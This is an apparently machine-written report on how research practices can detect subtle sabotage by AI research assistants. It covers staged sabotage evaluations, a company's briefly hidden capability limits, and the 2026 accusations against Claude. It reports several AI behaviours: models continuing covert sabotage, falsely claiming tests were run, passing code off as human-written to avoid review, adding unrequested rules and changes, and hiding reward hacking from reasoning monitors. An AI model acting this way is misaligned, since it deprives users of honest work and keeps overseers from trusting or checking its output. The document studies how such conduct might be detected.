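# Research workflow practices that make subtle sabotage by AI assistants detectable

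## What is research sabotage by an AI assistant, and which checks might expose it?

Research sabotage means deliberately introducing a flaw that makes a piece of research fail or mislead. This report considers possible sabotage by AI assistants, which are language models that write and run code for researchers. They often work as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person approving each step. The report focuses on research in machine learning, the field that builds such models. Almost everything in a machine-learning experiment is software, so an assistant can change almost all of it.

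Five ordinary research practices might expose such a flaw: rerunning the original code on the original data, reading the code, writing the experiment again from its description, comparing two programs that should agree, and recording the plan before seeing any results. All five developed in response to human mistakes and, in some cases, human fraud. How well they work against an assistant depends considerably on where in the experiment the flaw is.

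### How a machine-learning experiment runs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether their new method for getting a language model to answer questions beats an existing one. They first split a collection of questions into a training set for the model to learn from, a validation set to help choose between versions of the model, and a test set that should not be used until the end.

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps to improve its answers on the training set. The outcome depends on settings that the researcher chooses beforehand, such as the learning rate, which is the size of each step. Researchers usually find good settings by training several times with different values and comparing the validation scores, which is called tuning.

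Next, the researcher evaluates the trained model on the test questions. A separate program, the scorer, extracts an answer from each of the model's responses and compares it with the correct one. The share of correct answers is the accuracy. One accuracy figure means little alone, so the researcher runs the same evaluation on a baseline, an existing method that the new one should beat. The write-up describes the method and gives both scores in a table, and many researchers release their code with it.

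Assistants now act at every one of these points. In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at the company, according to the share prospectus reported in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Code is only part of research, and people still direct the development of the company's models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, proposes some experiments itself and checks proposed code changes for bugs, but that people are still better at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust.

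That last task gets harder as people see less of the work. Anthropic describes an April 2026 project in which a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, though the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment. Anyone relying on the 97% result would have had to trust or check a great deal of work that no person had done.

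Some "AI scientist" systems run the whole research workflow on their own. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, divide this workflow into hypothesis generation, experiment execution, paper writing and peer review. They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on a classification task they invented so that it could not have been in the systems' training data. They found flaws even though neither system had been told to cheat.

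### Honest errors and three kinds of flaw

A saboteur introduces a flaw so that the research will fail or mislead. An honest error can have the same effect without that purpose, and the two can leave identical traces in a program or a paper. It therefore helps to classify flaws by where they occur, without assuming a cause.

One example can illustrate all three kinds. In it, a new method and a baseline are equally good. With equal tuning, each answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly, so a sound paper would report no improvement.

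The first way to create a false improvement here is a code mismatch, in which the code does not do what the written method says. According to the paper, accuracy is measured over all 1,000 questions. But the scorer cannot extract an answer from 50 of the new method's responses, and it drops them instead of marking them wrong. This raises the new method's score from 80% (800/1,000) to 84.2% (800/950), while the baseline stays at 80%.

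Some real papers contain mismatches with their released code. *ReproBridge* (2026), a work on making machine-learning studies easier to reproduce, describes a paper that reports a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ while its released code uses 10⁻³. An agent-assisted search in the same work flagged 238 apparent contradictions between papers and code. No human validated them, so they cannot serve as an error rate, and their effect on the papers' scores is unknown.

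Researchers also disagree about what should count. *SciCoQA* (2026), which covers checking papers against their code, instructs a model to look for conflicts in formulas, algorithms, logic and other settings, but to ignore differences in learning rate and similar values because users can usually change them. It also excludes bugs unrelated to anything the paper describes. This scope is reasonable for judging whether a program implements a method. The broader definition is better for sabotage because one altered setting could decide which method wins.

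In a biased design, the code does what the paper describes, but the experiment's design favours one outcome. For example, the method section states that the new method got twenty tuning runs and the baseline got one. The new method scores 80%, and the baseline scores 76% with whatever settings its only run happened to use. Every number in the paper is correct, and a reader can see the problem by comparing the number of tuning runs.

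If the same paper had claimed equal tuning for both methods, the flaw would be a code mismatch. So the kind of flaw depends partly on the write-up, and disclosing a flaw changes its kind without making the comparison fairer.

A false report gives a result that the code did not produce, or presents one run picked from many without saying so. For example, a table might give 84% for the new method when the execution log, the record of what an agent ran, changed and saw, shows 80%. Selective reporting uses real results. Training includes random choices, so repeated runs of the same method give somewhat different scores. If those scores follow a bell curve around 80% with a standard deviation of two points, the best of twenty runs will score about 83.7% on average. Reporting only that run would make the method look almost four points better than it is.

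| Kind of flaw | Written method | What happened | Reported scores, new method against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code mismatch | Accuracy over all 1,000 questions | Scorer dropped 50 of the new method's responses | 84.2% against 80% |
| Biased design | Twenty tuning runs against one | Exactly that | 80% against 76% |
| False report | Accuracy over all 1,000 questions | Both methods scored 80% in the log | 84% against 80% |

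None of these gaps would look suspicious. With 1,000 questions per method, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is a little under two points, so a four-point gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Luo and colleagues found flaws similar to all three in the two systems they studied. Both systems occasionally invented a dataset or used only part of the one supplied, without saying so in the finished papers. When asked to pick four benchmarks (standard test sets) from twenty, they tended to take those with strong published scores or the first few on the list. Both also chose which experiments to report using an internal reward that had access to test results, so they favoured runs that happened to do well on the test set. However, neither system used test data during training, and the researchers found no evidence of deliberate metric misuse. The findings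 show that an automated workflow can produce such flaws without a saboteur, but two systems from 2025 on one artificial task are not enough to establish how common the flaws are today.

Sabotage can also make a good method look bad. If the scorer wrongly dropped correct answers from a method that worked, the lab might abandon the method. That flaw could be harder to catch than an inflated score, because failed ideas often go unpublished and few people recheck them.

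### Detecting a flaw and proving intent

Anyone who reads the scorer closely enough can establish that it dropped 50 responses, but whether the assistant intended this is a separate question. The 2026 accusations that Claude had sabotaged its users' work raise both questions.

Investigators of human research misconduct have long had to judge a researcher's state of mind. In the United States, the Office of Research Integrity oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the Public Health Service. Under the rules in its *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026), misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. The evidence must show, on the balance of probabilities, that the researcher acted intentionally (aiming to carry out the act), knowingly (aware of the act) or recklessly (indifferent to a known risk of misconduct). A departure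 from accepted practice does not prove recklessness unless the person knew of the risk. The office counts state of mind among the most challenging issues in these cases, even though investigators can read a suspect's emails, compare drafts on a hard drive and interview witnesses.

These rules govern people, and only some of the methods apply to a model. An execution log can replace drafts and file histories, and may be more complete than any record a human researcher keeps. Interviews are much less useful, because a model's explanation of why it wrote a line of code may not describe what actually led to the line.

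A pattern of favourable errors is weaker evidence of intent in an AI assistant than in a person. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) recommends asking whether a flaw is a single occurrence or one of a series, and whether most of the errors pushed the data towards the hypothesis. In a person, a long run of such errors suggests intent, but an AI workflow that keeps whatever scores well will also produce one, regardless of the model's aims. Repetition is also weaker evidence for an assistant because copies of one model may make the same innocent mistake for thousands of users.

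A check that finds the flaw is valuable even if no one can tell whether the assistant introduced it deliberately. Once someone repairs the scorer, the new method's accuracy falls back to 80% and the supposed improvement disappears. The lab can then correct the paper, look for the same flaw in the assistant's other work and keep the log in case of a later inquiry.

A check's success rate on accidental errors may overstate how well it would catch sabotage, because a capable saboteur could anticipate the check and choose a flaw that it tends to miss.

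### The five practices

In a reproducibility check, someone runs the authors' code on their data and compares the output with the published numbers. If the two match, the study is computationally reproducible. The check directly tests the step from program to results table.

In code review, a person or another AI model reads the program, or often just a proposed change before it is added to the rest of the code. Reviewers look for bugs, and if they have the paper, they can also look for places where the code departs from the method it describes.

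In an independent reimplementation, a second researcher or model rewrites the experiment from its description without seeing the original code. If the two versions give different results, the cause may be a flaw in either program or a gap in the description, and someone has to find out which.

In differential testing, researchers give the same input to two programs that should agree, such as two scorers marking the same 1,000 responses, and investigate any difference. If there is no second program, they can use a metamorphic test, which changes the input in a way whose effect is known in advance. For example, shuffling the order of the questions should not change the accuracy.

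In preregistration, researchers record their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before the experiment, usually with a date they cannot later alter. Readers can then compare the plan with the finished paper.

A checker's accuracy also depends on what it can see. When Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether studies contained the pitfalls they were looking for, it was right 51% of the time when given only the paper and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

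That kind of accuracy combines recall, the share of real flaws that a check finds, with the false-positive rate, the share of sound work that it wrongly flags. It is better to measure these separately, because a reviewer who objects to everything has perfect recall but is useless. Measuring recall requires knowing how many flaws there are. That number is unknown for real papers, so experimenters plant errors in papers or programs and count how many the checkers find.

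A check's false-positive rate matters more when flaws are rare. If 20 of 1,000 studies contain a serious flaw, a check with 70% recall and a 10% false-positive rate will find 14 of them. It will also flag 98 of the 980 sound studies, so only 14 of its 112 alarms, or one in eight, will be real. Someone must investigate all 112, and a lab with too few people to do that may start ignoring the alarms.

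In a separate line of research, researchers instruct AI models to sabotage tasks and measure how often monitoring systems catch them. The following sections cover what ordinary research practice can find, so they leave out those results and draw on planted-error experiments, audits of published work, exposed frauds and the disputes of 2026.

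## Have AI assistants sabotaged research, and how could anyone tell?

No public evidence yet shows that an AI assistant decided on its own to sabotage a user's research. In staged tests, models do so rarely or never. But in June 2026 Anthropic weakened one of its models for some AI development work without telling users when it was doing so. In November, several developers accused the company's models of wrecking their projects. The accusations drew millions of views, and the first controlled test followed within days.

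### Staged tests

Researchers test for unprompted sabotage by giving a model an ordinary task and an opportunity to ruin it, without suggesting that it should. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes such a test, which Kirk, Souly and colleagues ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Four Claude models acted as research agents inside a leading AI company, working on safety research that they had chances to undermine. None of them sabotaged it. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 Preview also almost never refused the work, but all four models sometimes completed only part of a task. Those unfinished tasks are hard to classify because a model that deliberately does less than it could may leave the same evidence as one that got stuck.

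In a harder test, the researchers started each model partway through a run in which earlier steps had already begun to undermine the research, to see whether it would continue. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. In most of Mythos Preview's cases, its written reasoning did not match what it produced. The researchers took this mismatch, which the finished code alone would not have shown, as a sign of covert sabotage.

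Opus 4.7 Preview may have a clean record partly because it recognised that it was in a test. It was notably more likely than the other models to do so without prompting. However, all four models rarely noticed that someone else had written the earlier steps. Kirk and colleagues also caution that they covered a limited range of scenarios.

In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini models in 17 simulated scenarios with incentives for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Many of these cases came from what the researchers call overeagerness, where the model committed too fully to a role or pursued its assigned goal too hard. They also built an automated investigator that varied the scenarios to find what caused the misbehaviour. When they made the settings more realistic and removed nudges towards misbehaviour, the rate fell close to zero.

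That fall is reassuring, because a model that was hiding its intentions from testers should behave worse as a test becomes harder to recognise. But it does not make the risk negligible for a large lab. If the true rate were one run in a thousand, a lab running 10,000 agent sessions a month would have about ten cases to find each month.

Newer models have shown a different weakness, misreporting their own work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists several ways in which Mythos 5 fell short of human researchers. (The two are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards for general release.) In one case, Mythos 5 told users that it had tested its work end to end when it had not. In another, it reported a security issue based on a test it never ran, and in a third, it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

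These are false reports, and one was also a deliberate attempt to avoid review. A model that has learned to get tasks marked as finished could behave this way without trying to make the research fail.

*Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's own system card, that Mythos 5.2, a November 2026 model, quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A user might well experience this as sabotage, but it is at least easy to notice, since an experiment that never ran produces no results.

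### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

The one confirmed case of covertly weakened assistance resulted from a decision by Anthropic. When it released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the company restricted the model's help with several sensitive subjects. Cybersecurity and biology requests that triggered the restriction went to a less capable model, and the user could see the switch. But for frontier AI development, the safeguards would "not be visible to the user", according to a passage from the original system card that a reader copied into the Hacker News thread *System Card*. The passage lists targeted requests such as building pipelines for pretraining (a language model's first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and designs for AI chips.

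*Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes more of the same passage, which lists three ways to make the model less effective. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt before the model received it. It could add a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of its parameters or a small add-on.

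Anthropic said it introduced the restriction because it might otherwise speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it expected the restriction to leave the vast majority of AI research unaffected.

Researchers objected, and the policy lasted two days. On June 11, Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that the company had told *Wired* it was reversing the policy. Anthropic rewrote the system card the same day and recorded the change in its changelog. When a request in Anthropic's apps triggers the restriction, Anthropic now sends it to an Opus model and notifies the user. For developers who connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic blocks such requests by default and gives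 a reason.

Whether the original policy was sabotage depends on how much weight one gives to its purpose. Anthropic meant to make certain work go less well and to hide from users when it did so. It did not describe inserting false results or planting bugs. *Claude-Sabotage* (Cornelißen, 2026) recounts that Tim Sweeney, the head of the games company Epic, later argued that silently degrading a model on tasks that compete with its maker's business is sabotage, but openly refusing them is not. Under this report's definition, the policy would count as sabotage if the weakened help was meant to make a research project fail, but not if it was meant only to withhold an advantage.

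The case also shows a gap in the checks available to users. A steering vector leaves no entry in an execution log, and a reviewer reading the code might find only mediocre work with no identifiable flaw. The most promising check would have been to compare results on the same kind of programming task with and without a link to frontier AI development, repeated often enough to separate a real drop from chance. Nobody needed to do this because Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the system card.

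### The accusations of November 2026

Anthropic took a different approach with its next major upgrade. In passages Breunig quotes from *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026), the company disclosed that during training it had limited advances in the research skills that could most directly accelerate AI development. It said the new models would perform at about the level of the older Opus 5.5 in areas such as optimising code for AI chips and improving the architecture of language models. Anthropic added that it did not alter these abilities while serving the model to users, and that a few subjects would trigger a visible switch to Opus 5.

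Two weeks later, the AI developer Pietro Schirano posted that Claude models would try to sabotage research "at every stage". He had built a tool, DoNotSabotage, that sent such work to models from OpenAI or Google instead. According to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026), the post drew nearly 3 million views.

A developer who posts as Astropulse then compared two image models trained on his own artwork, one built with Claude and trained for 24,000 steps, the other built with Google's Gemini Neon and trained for only 4,000. He later had Gemini Neon audit his other projects. He reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched" and that removing its changes made inference (running a trained model) 1.6 times faster.

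The speed-up is the most useful part of this evidence because anyone with both versions of the code could measure it. It suggests that the earlier code was slower than it needed to be, which is common in software even without sabotage. The image comparison is weaker because it covers only one project from each assistant, and ordinary choices about the learning rate or image preparation can change how quickly a model learns.

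The audit had no control either. To show that Claude's code was unusual, Gemini Neon would have needed to examine similar code from other authors without knowing who wrote which. An auditor that finds something suspicious in every project may do so no matter who wrote the code. A later section covers how reliable AI reviewers are in general.

凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports two accusations against Claude by Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper.AI. He said Claude had quietly added rules to the company's attraction model so that it ignored users' stated preferences about skin colour, and had deliberately broken a model that estimated IQ. The extracts he published from the company's Claude and Slack logs appear to show Claude interfering as an engineer tried to let users match by race and skin colour. Kozloski thought Claude had invented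 an ethical rule and passed it along through its sub-agents, the additional agents it gives parts of a task.

Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work, in remarks carried by Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). He wrote that Claude makes mistakes that other agents may find, but he did not count these as sabotage. He acknowledged the two days of hidden limits in June and called them a mistake. He said the limits in Fable 5.2 reduce what the model can do but do not silently damage anyone's work.

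Arbus attributed some of the reports to overcaution, saying that on long tasks Claude could hold too firmly to rules it had made for itself. According to 凤凰网, he also argued against a link to the new restrictions, because Anthropic had seen the same behaviour outside machine-learning research and in models that had not gone through the Fable 5.2 training changes.

His denial covers only what Anthropic trained Claude to do, and training can produce habits that nobody intended, including the overcaution he described. Kozloski still has a real complaint. If Kozloski's account is right, his engineers asked for one behaviour and received code with another, and nobody told them, which is a code mismatch whatever the motive.

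An overcautious change can also be intentional. A model that deliberately adds a rule its user did not want would meet the US misconduct standard for an intentional act, even if it was trying to prevent harm rather than to make the project fail. An investigator therefore has to ask separately whether the model meant to make the change, whether it concealed it, and what the change was for.

### Unrequested changes and apologies

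Drew Breunig, founder of the AI company Cmpnd, offered a more ordinary explanation for many of the reports. AI companies build models to be proactive because users dislike constant questions. An agent on a long task therefore makes many decisions that nobody specified, and produces more work than its user can review. Users see those decisions as initiative if they agree with them and as incompetence or sabotage if they don't.

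When Breunig made an offhand remark or noted a question for later in his own experiments, Claude would change several variables in the next run without telling him. He then had to find the changes and repeat the run. He largely solved the problem by writing standing instructions that told Claude to base each hypothesis on observations, hold other variables fixed and test one thing at a time.

He had seen similar behaviour from GPT and GLM models, and even from models with their guardrails removed. If hidden restrictions at Anthropic were the cause, other companies' models should not behave the same way. This is one developer's experience, without counts, so it cannot show how many of the November reports have the same explanation. Other researchers can easily test the explanation by adding similar instructions and seeing whether the unwanted changes stop.

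A change that an AI agent makes without reporting it can do as much damage as deliberate sabotage. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training method helps, and the agent also changes the learning rate. Any improvement might come from either change. The researcher may credit the method in good faith, and a reader of the paper will have no reason to doubt it.

Several accusers also asked Claude to explain itself. Schirano reported that the model would admit to a mistake but give no reason. Breunig objects that a model will almost always apologise to a displeased user, even for a good decision, especially at the end of a long, disappointing session. He suggests testing this by pretending to be angry after the model has done excellent work, and says it will give in.

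That demonstration effectively serves as a control for confessions. If a model apologises as readily for sound code as for broken code, its apology can't be used to tell which one it wrote. Questioning the model can still produce leads. Breunig notes that asking a model why it did something often turns up context from hundreds of lines earlier, such as a forgotten instruction, which the user can then look for in the log.

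As of November 27, he had seen only screenshots and second-hand accounts, not full execution logs or experiments that others could repeat. He considered the claim of silent, active sabotage unsubstantiated.

### Du's experiment

Xinya Du provided a repeatable experiment within days of the first accusation. Du's *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) keeps the model and tasks the same and varies only what Claude is told about its code. In the first group of sessions, Claude was given only the task. In the second, it was also told that the code would become training data for a new model. In the third, it was told this and that no human would review the output. If Claude undermined AI development when it expected to go unnoticed, its work should be worst in the third group.

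The first version covered 295 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Opus 5.5. The main task came from KernelBench, a test in which the agent rewrites part of a neural network as kernels, small programs that run directly on a graphics processor. A session succeeded only if the kernel compiled, gave the same answers as the original on fresh random inputs, and ran faster than the original. Claude's description of its work did not affect the score.

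In the first run, on eight network architectures, the success rate was 92% with the plain task and 69% with the unreviewed framing. This seemed to support the accusers, but a time limit could account for some of the difference. Cornelißen reports that 39% of the unreviewed sessions reached the 20-minute limit, against 5% of the plain ones. However, five of the seven interrupted sessions that had saved a kernel still passed.

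Du then repeated the experiment on 36 new architectures. The gap shrank to 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% worse to 11% better, according to figures quoted in らぼまる's *Claude Code、タスク指示文の影響を予備検証* (2026). That interval is wide enough to include both a serious effect and no effect. Sabotage also doesn't easily explain why the sessions told only about the training data did worse than those also told that nobody would check.

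For the second task, Du planted a bug in a training script for nanoGPT, a small language model, and asked Claude to find and fix it. Claude succeeded in all 81 sessions. It took about 19% more turns per session under the unreviewed framing (5.7, up from 4.8), but the median time stayed at 91 to 92 seconds and the repaired script trained equally well.

A later update raised the total to 855 sessions. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) describes a fourth framing, in which a staff engineer would review every line and sign off by name, and a longer, 60-minute limit. Roughly nine in ten kernels now passed under every framing. The unreviewed sessions still ran 25% longer than the plain ones and took 22% more turns. Sessions with the promised review ran slightly shorter than the plain ones, but that difference was not statistically significant. Claude fixed the nanoGPT bug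 in all 162 sessions.

| | First kernel run | Larger rerun | 60-minute run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain against unreviewed framing | 92% against 69% passed | Gap of 7%, inconclusive | About nine in ten passed under each |
| Time limit | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |

The framing changed how much work Claude did more reliably than it changed the quality of the result. Du argues that this does not look like sandbagging, the deliberate holding back of effort, because Claude did more work. Claude may check its code more carefully when it believes nobody else will. The number of extra turns cannot confirm this, since a model could also use them for concealment. Someone would have to read the logs and classify what Claude did in those turns.

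The clean record on nanoGPT also leaves room for rare or slight sabotage. If Claude had deliberately botched the repair in 1% of sessions, 162 successes in a row would still occur about one time in five. Du reran each repaired script for 2,500 iterations and accepted it if its best validation loss, a measure of prediction error on unseen text, fell between 1.361 and 1.511, the range that the original bug-free script had produced. A flaw that made training slightly worse could stay inside that range in any one session. It would be more likely to show up in the average result, which did not differ between framings in the first version.

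Du did not test some of the accusations. The study tested Opus 5.5, not Fable 5.2, the model whose AI research skills Anthropic had limited. It used only two kinds of task, both much shorter than the projects in the complaints. It had no comparison task unrelated to AI, so the extra effort might appear in any task where an agent is told that nobody will review its work. In the first kernel run, Claude could have read comments in the checking script that described the study's purpose. The script was identical under every framing, but its comments might have affected Claude's behavior more under some framings than others.

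### Separating intent from other causes

Most of the November reports could be explained in four ways: the model meant to do harm, it followed one of its own rules too strictly, it lacked the skill, or it made an ordinary error. Even when the finished code looks the same, these explanations predict different logs and different results when someone repeats the task under changed conditions.

| Explanation | What the full log should contain | What repeated runs should show |
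|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | Harmful steps that the model's reasoning or summary conceals | More damage when the model expects no review, or on particular subjects |
| Overcaution | A rule the user never gave, followed by changes that enforce it | The same change wherever the rule applies, including outside AI research |
| Limited capability | Genuine attempts that fall short | Similar failures under every framing, with stronger models succeeding |
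| Error | A wrong step with no sign of a purpose | Failures that do not depend on who will review the work |

A full log must include the prompts, the model's visible reasoning, every command, every file change and the work of any sub-agents. Screenshots leave out steps that might explain a strange decision, and the person posting them can choose the worst moment. Logs are most informative when the model's actions contradict a rule it stated or an action it described. They help less when the reasoning doesn't mention the flaw, because a careless model and a careful saboteur could both leave it out.

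Repeated runs help separate a tendency from bad luck, but detecting small differences takes many sessions. A tester needs about 200 independent sessions under each framing to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes nearly 1,800 under each. If success rates were the only evidence, a model that sabotaged 3% of its sessions could pass unnoticed in any experiment that an individual developer could afford. Reading the logs of the failed sessions is a cheaper way to look for behaviour that rare.

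The comparison also needs a control, and Cornelißen recommends including a neutral task. If Claude also makes unrequested changes to a weather app, AI development is probably not the trigger. Cornelißen also recommends changing only the context, starting each run in a fresh session and recording results separately from effort. A tester should choose the measure of success and the number of sessions beforehand, and keep file names and comments from revealing the purpose of the test.

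A blind comparison could settle whether Claude's code is unusually flawed. The tester would collect solutions to the same tasks from Claude, other models and human programmers, remove the names, and mix in some programs with planted errors and some known to be sound. A reviewer would then examine them all, and the results on the added programs would show how far to trust the reviewer. If Gemini Neon had flagged Claude's projects far more often than the others under these conditions, Astropulse's audit would have been strong evidence that Claude's code was worse, though still not evidence of a motive.

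A hidden limit like the one in the original Fable 5, a limit built in during training, and a model's own reluctance can each make the model's help worse on one subject but not on others. Users can measure this pattern from outside, but to find out which of the three caused it, they would need Anthropic's records of how it trained the model and what it did to requests before the model answered them.

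## How do errors and fraud in published science come to light?

Serious flaws in research usually come to light after publication, and peer reviewers seldom find them. A close colleague, a rival laboratory or someone trying to build on the result is more likely to notice them, especially with access to the raw data. Labs deciding how to check an AI assistant's work can learn from how past flaws were found, although the known cases exclude flaws that nobody has found.

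### Honest errors

One of the best-documented errors in machine learning is data leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model during training. The model then scores better on the test than it would on new cases. For example, a medical team might put one of a patient's scans in the training set and another in the test set, and the model could learn to recognise the patient instead of the disease.

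In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan gathered reviews from 17 fields that use machine learning. The reviewers had found errors in a total of 329 papers. They found problems in all 62 radiology papers they examined and all 17 satellite imaging papers, but in only 11 of 58 software engineering papers. The reviewers chose papers in different ways and looked for different problems, so an average of these rates would mean little.

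Kapoor and Narayanan then examined research on predicting civil wars. Several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method. All of those results failed to reproduce because of leakage. When the errors were corrected, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. Nobody could have caught these errors just by reading the papers.

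A program can find some other errors from the text alone. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, the degrees of freedom (a number that reflects the amount of data) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. The first two determine the third, so the program statcheck recalculates the p-value and flags any mismatch. If a paper reports a t-statistic of 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom and p = 0.04, the correct p-value is about 0.07, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level.

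Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight major journals. Half of the papers that used significance tests contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained an error large enough that it may have changed the conclusion. These larger errors were more common among results reported as significant. Researchers may recheck a disappointing number more carefully than a welcome one, which could produce this pattern without any dishonesty.

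*Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science*, an earlier audit, found at least one inconsistent p-value in 63% of articles and a serious one in about 20%. The researchers also asked authors whether they had shared the statistical work with a colleague, and found no link between sharing it and making fewer errors.

Statcheck misses results that do not follow the standard format. In a test on 48 hand-coded articles, it extracted 648 of 1,120 results, according to *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results*. That paper seems to misreport the Nuijten audit as covering 39,717 articles, 42% of them with checkable results. Nuijten and colleagues found such results in more than half of their 30,717 articles. One mistyped digit in the article count would explain both differences.

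Machine-learning papers contain many errors too. For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from the language model GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from two leading conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. The checker looked for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text, then made a second pass to remove false alarms. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99% of papers. Most were minor, but 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers had at least one that the checker rated potentially substantive, meaning it could change a result or seriously mislead a reader.

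The researchers examined 316 of the flagged mistakes themselves and confirmed 263, or 83%. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held for the whole sample, the true average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60). This estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

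The average at NeurIPS rose from 3.8 mistakes per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and some increase remained when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper. Overworked reviewers may be part of the reason, since submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 for 2026. However, Bianchi and colleagues did not test the cause, and their count leaves out flaws that exist only in the code. When researchers reran the analyses of 110 economics and political science articles, they found coding errors in about a quarter of them.

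A single coding error can mislead a field for years. In 2001, Geoffrey Chang, a crystallographer at the Scripps Research Institute in California, published the structure of MsbA, a protein that moves molecules across bacterial membranes. The software his lab had written to process X-ray measurements swapped two columns of data, which inverted the map from which the team built the structure. The lab used the same software on other proteins, and the error spread to further papers.

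Some biochemists had results that did not fit Chang's structure, but the error came to light only after Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Zurich published a very different structure for a related protein in September 2006. Chang then looked for the cause, found the swapped columns and retracted five papers. Rerunning his program on his data would have produced the same wrong structure. The papers also seemed to support one another because they used the same faulty software.

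Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut its developers did not want. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well, which affected this evidence.

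The run was small and not part of any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking rose by 26% in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

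Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. Google could see the problem because it compared the reasoning with the solutions, and runs with each other.

### How common misconduct is

Surveys of researchers give the most direct estimate of how many cheat, but they depend on people admitting it. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined seven surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data or results at least once (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 4.5%). Up to 34% admitted to other questionable practices.

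A later Dutch survey of 6,813 researchers found higher rates over a shorter period. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* reports that 4.3% admitted to fabricating data in the previous three years and 4.2% to falsifying it. The survey used a randomised response method, in which chance decides whether a person answers truthfully or gives a set reply. A single answer therefore doesn't reveal whether that person committed misconduct, but the researchers know the odds and can work out the overall rate. This extra protection may be one reason more people confessed.

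Researchers report far more misconduct by others than by themselves. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* summarises three meta-analyses in which between 14% and 30% of researchers said they had seen a colleague falsify, fabricate or plagiarise. Several people may have seen the same incident, so these figures do not give the share of researchers who cheat. They suggest that colleagues often know about misconduct that never becomes public.

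Examining raw data gives a different kind of estimate. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 randomised trials (which assign patients to treatments by chance) submitted to the journal between 2017 and 2020. He judged that 73 (14%) contained false data and that 43 (8%) were so flawed that he called them "zombie" trials, according to *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*.

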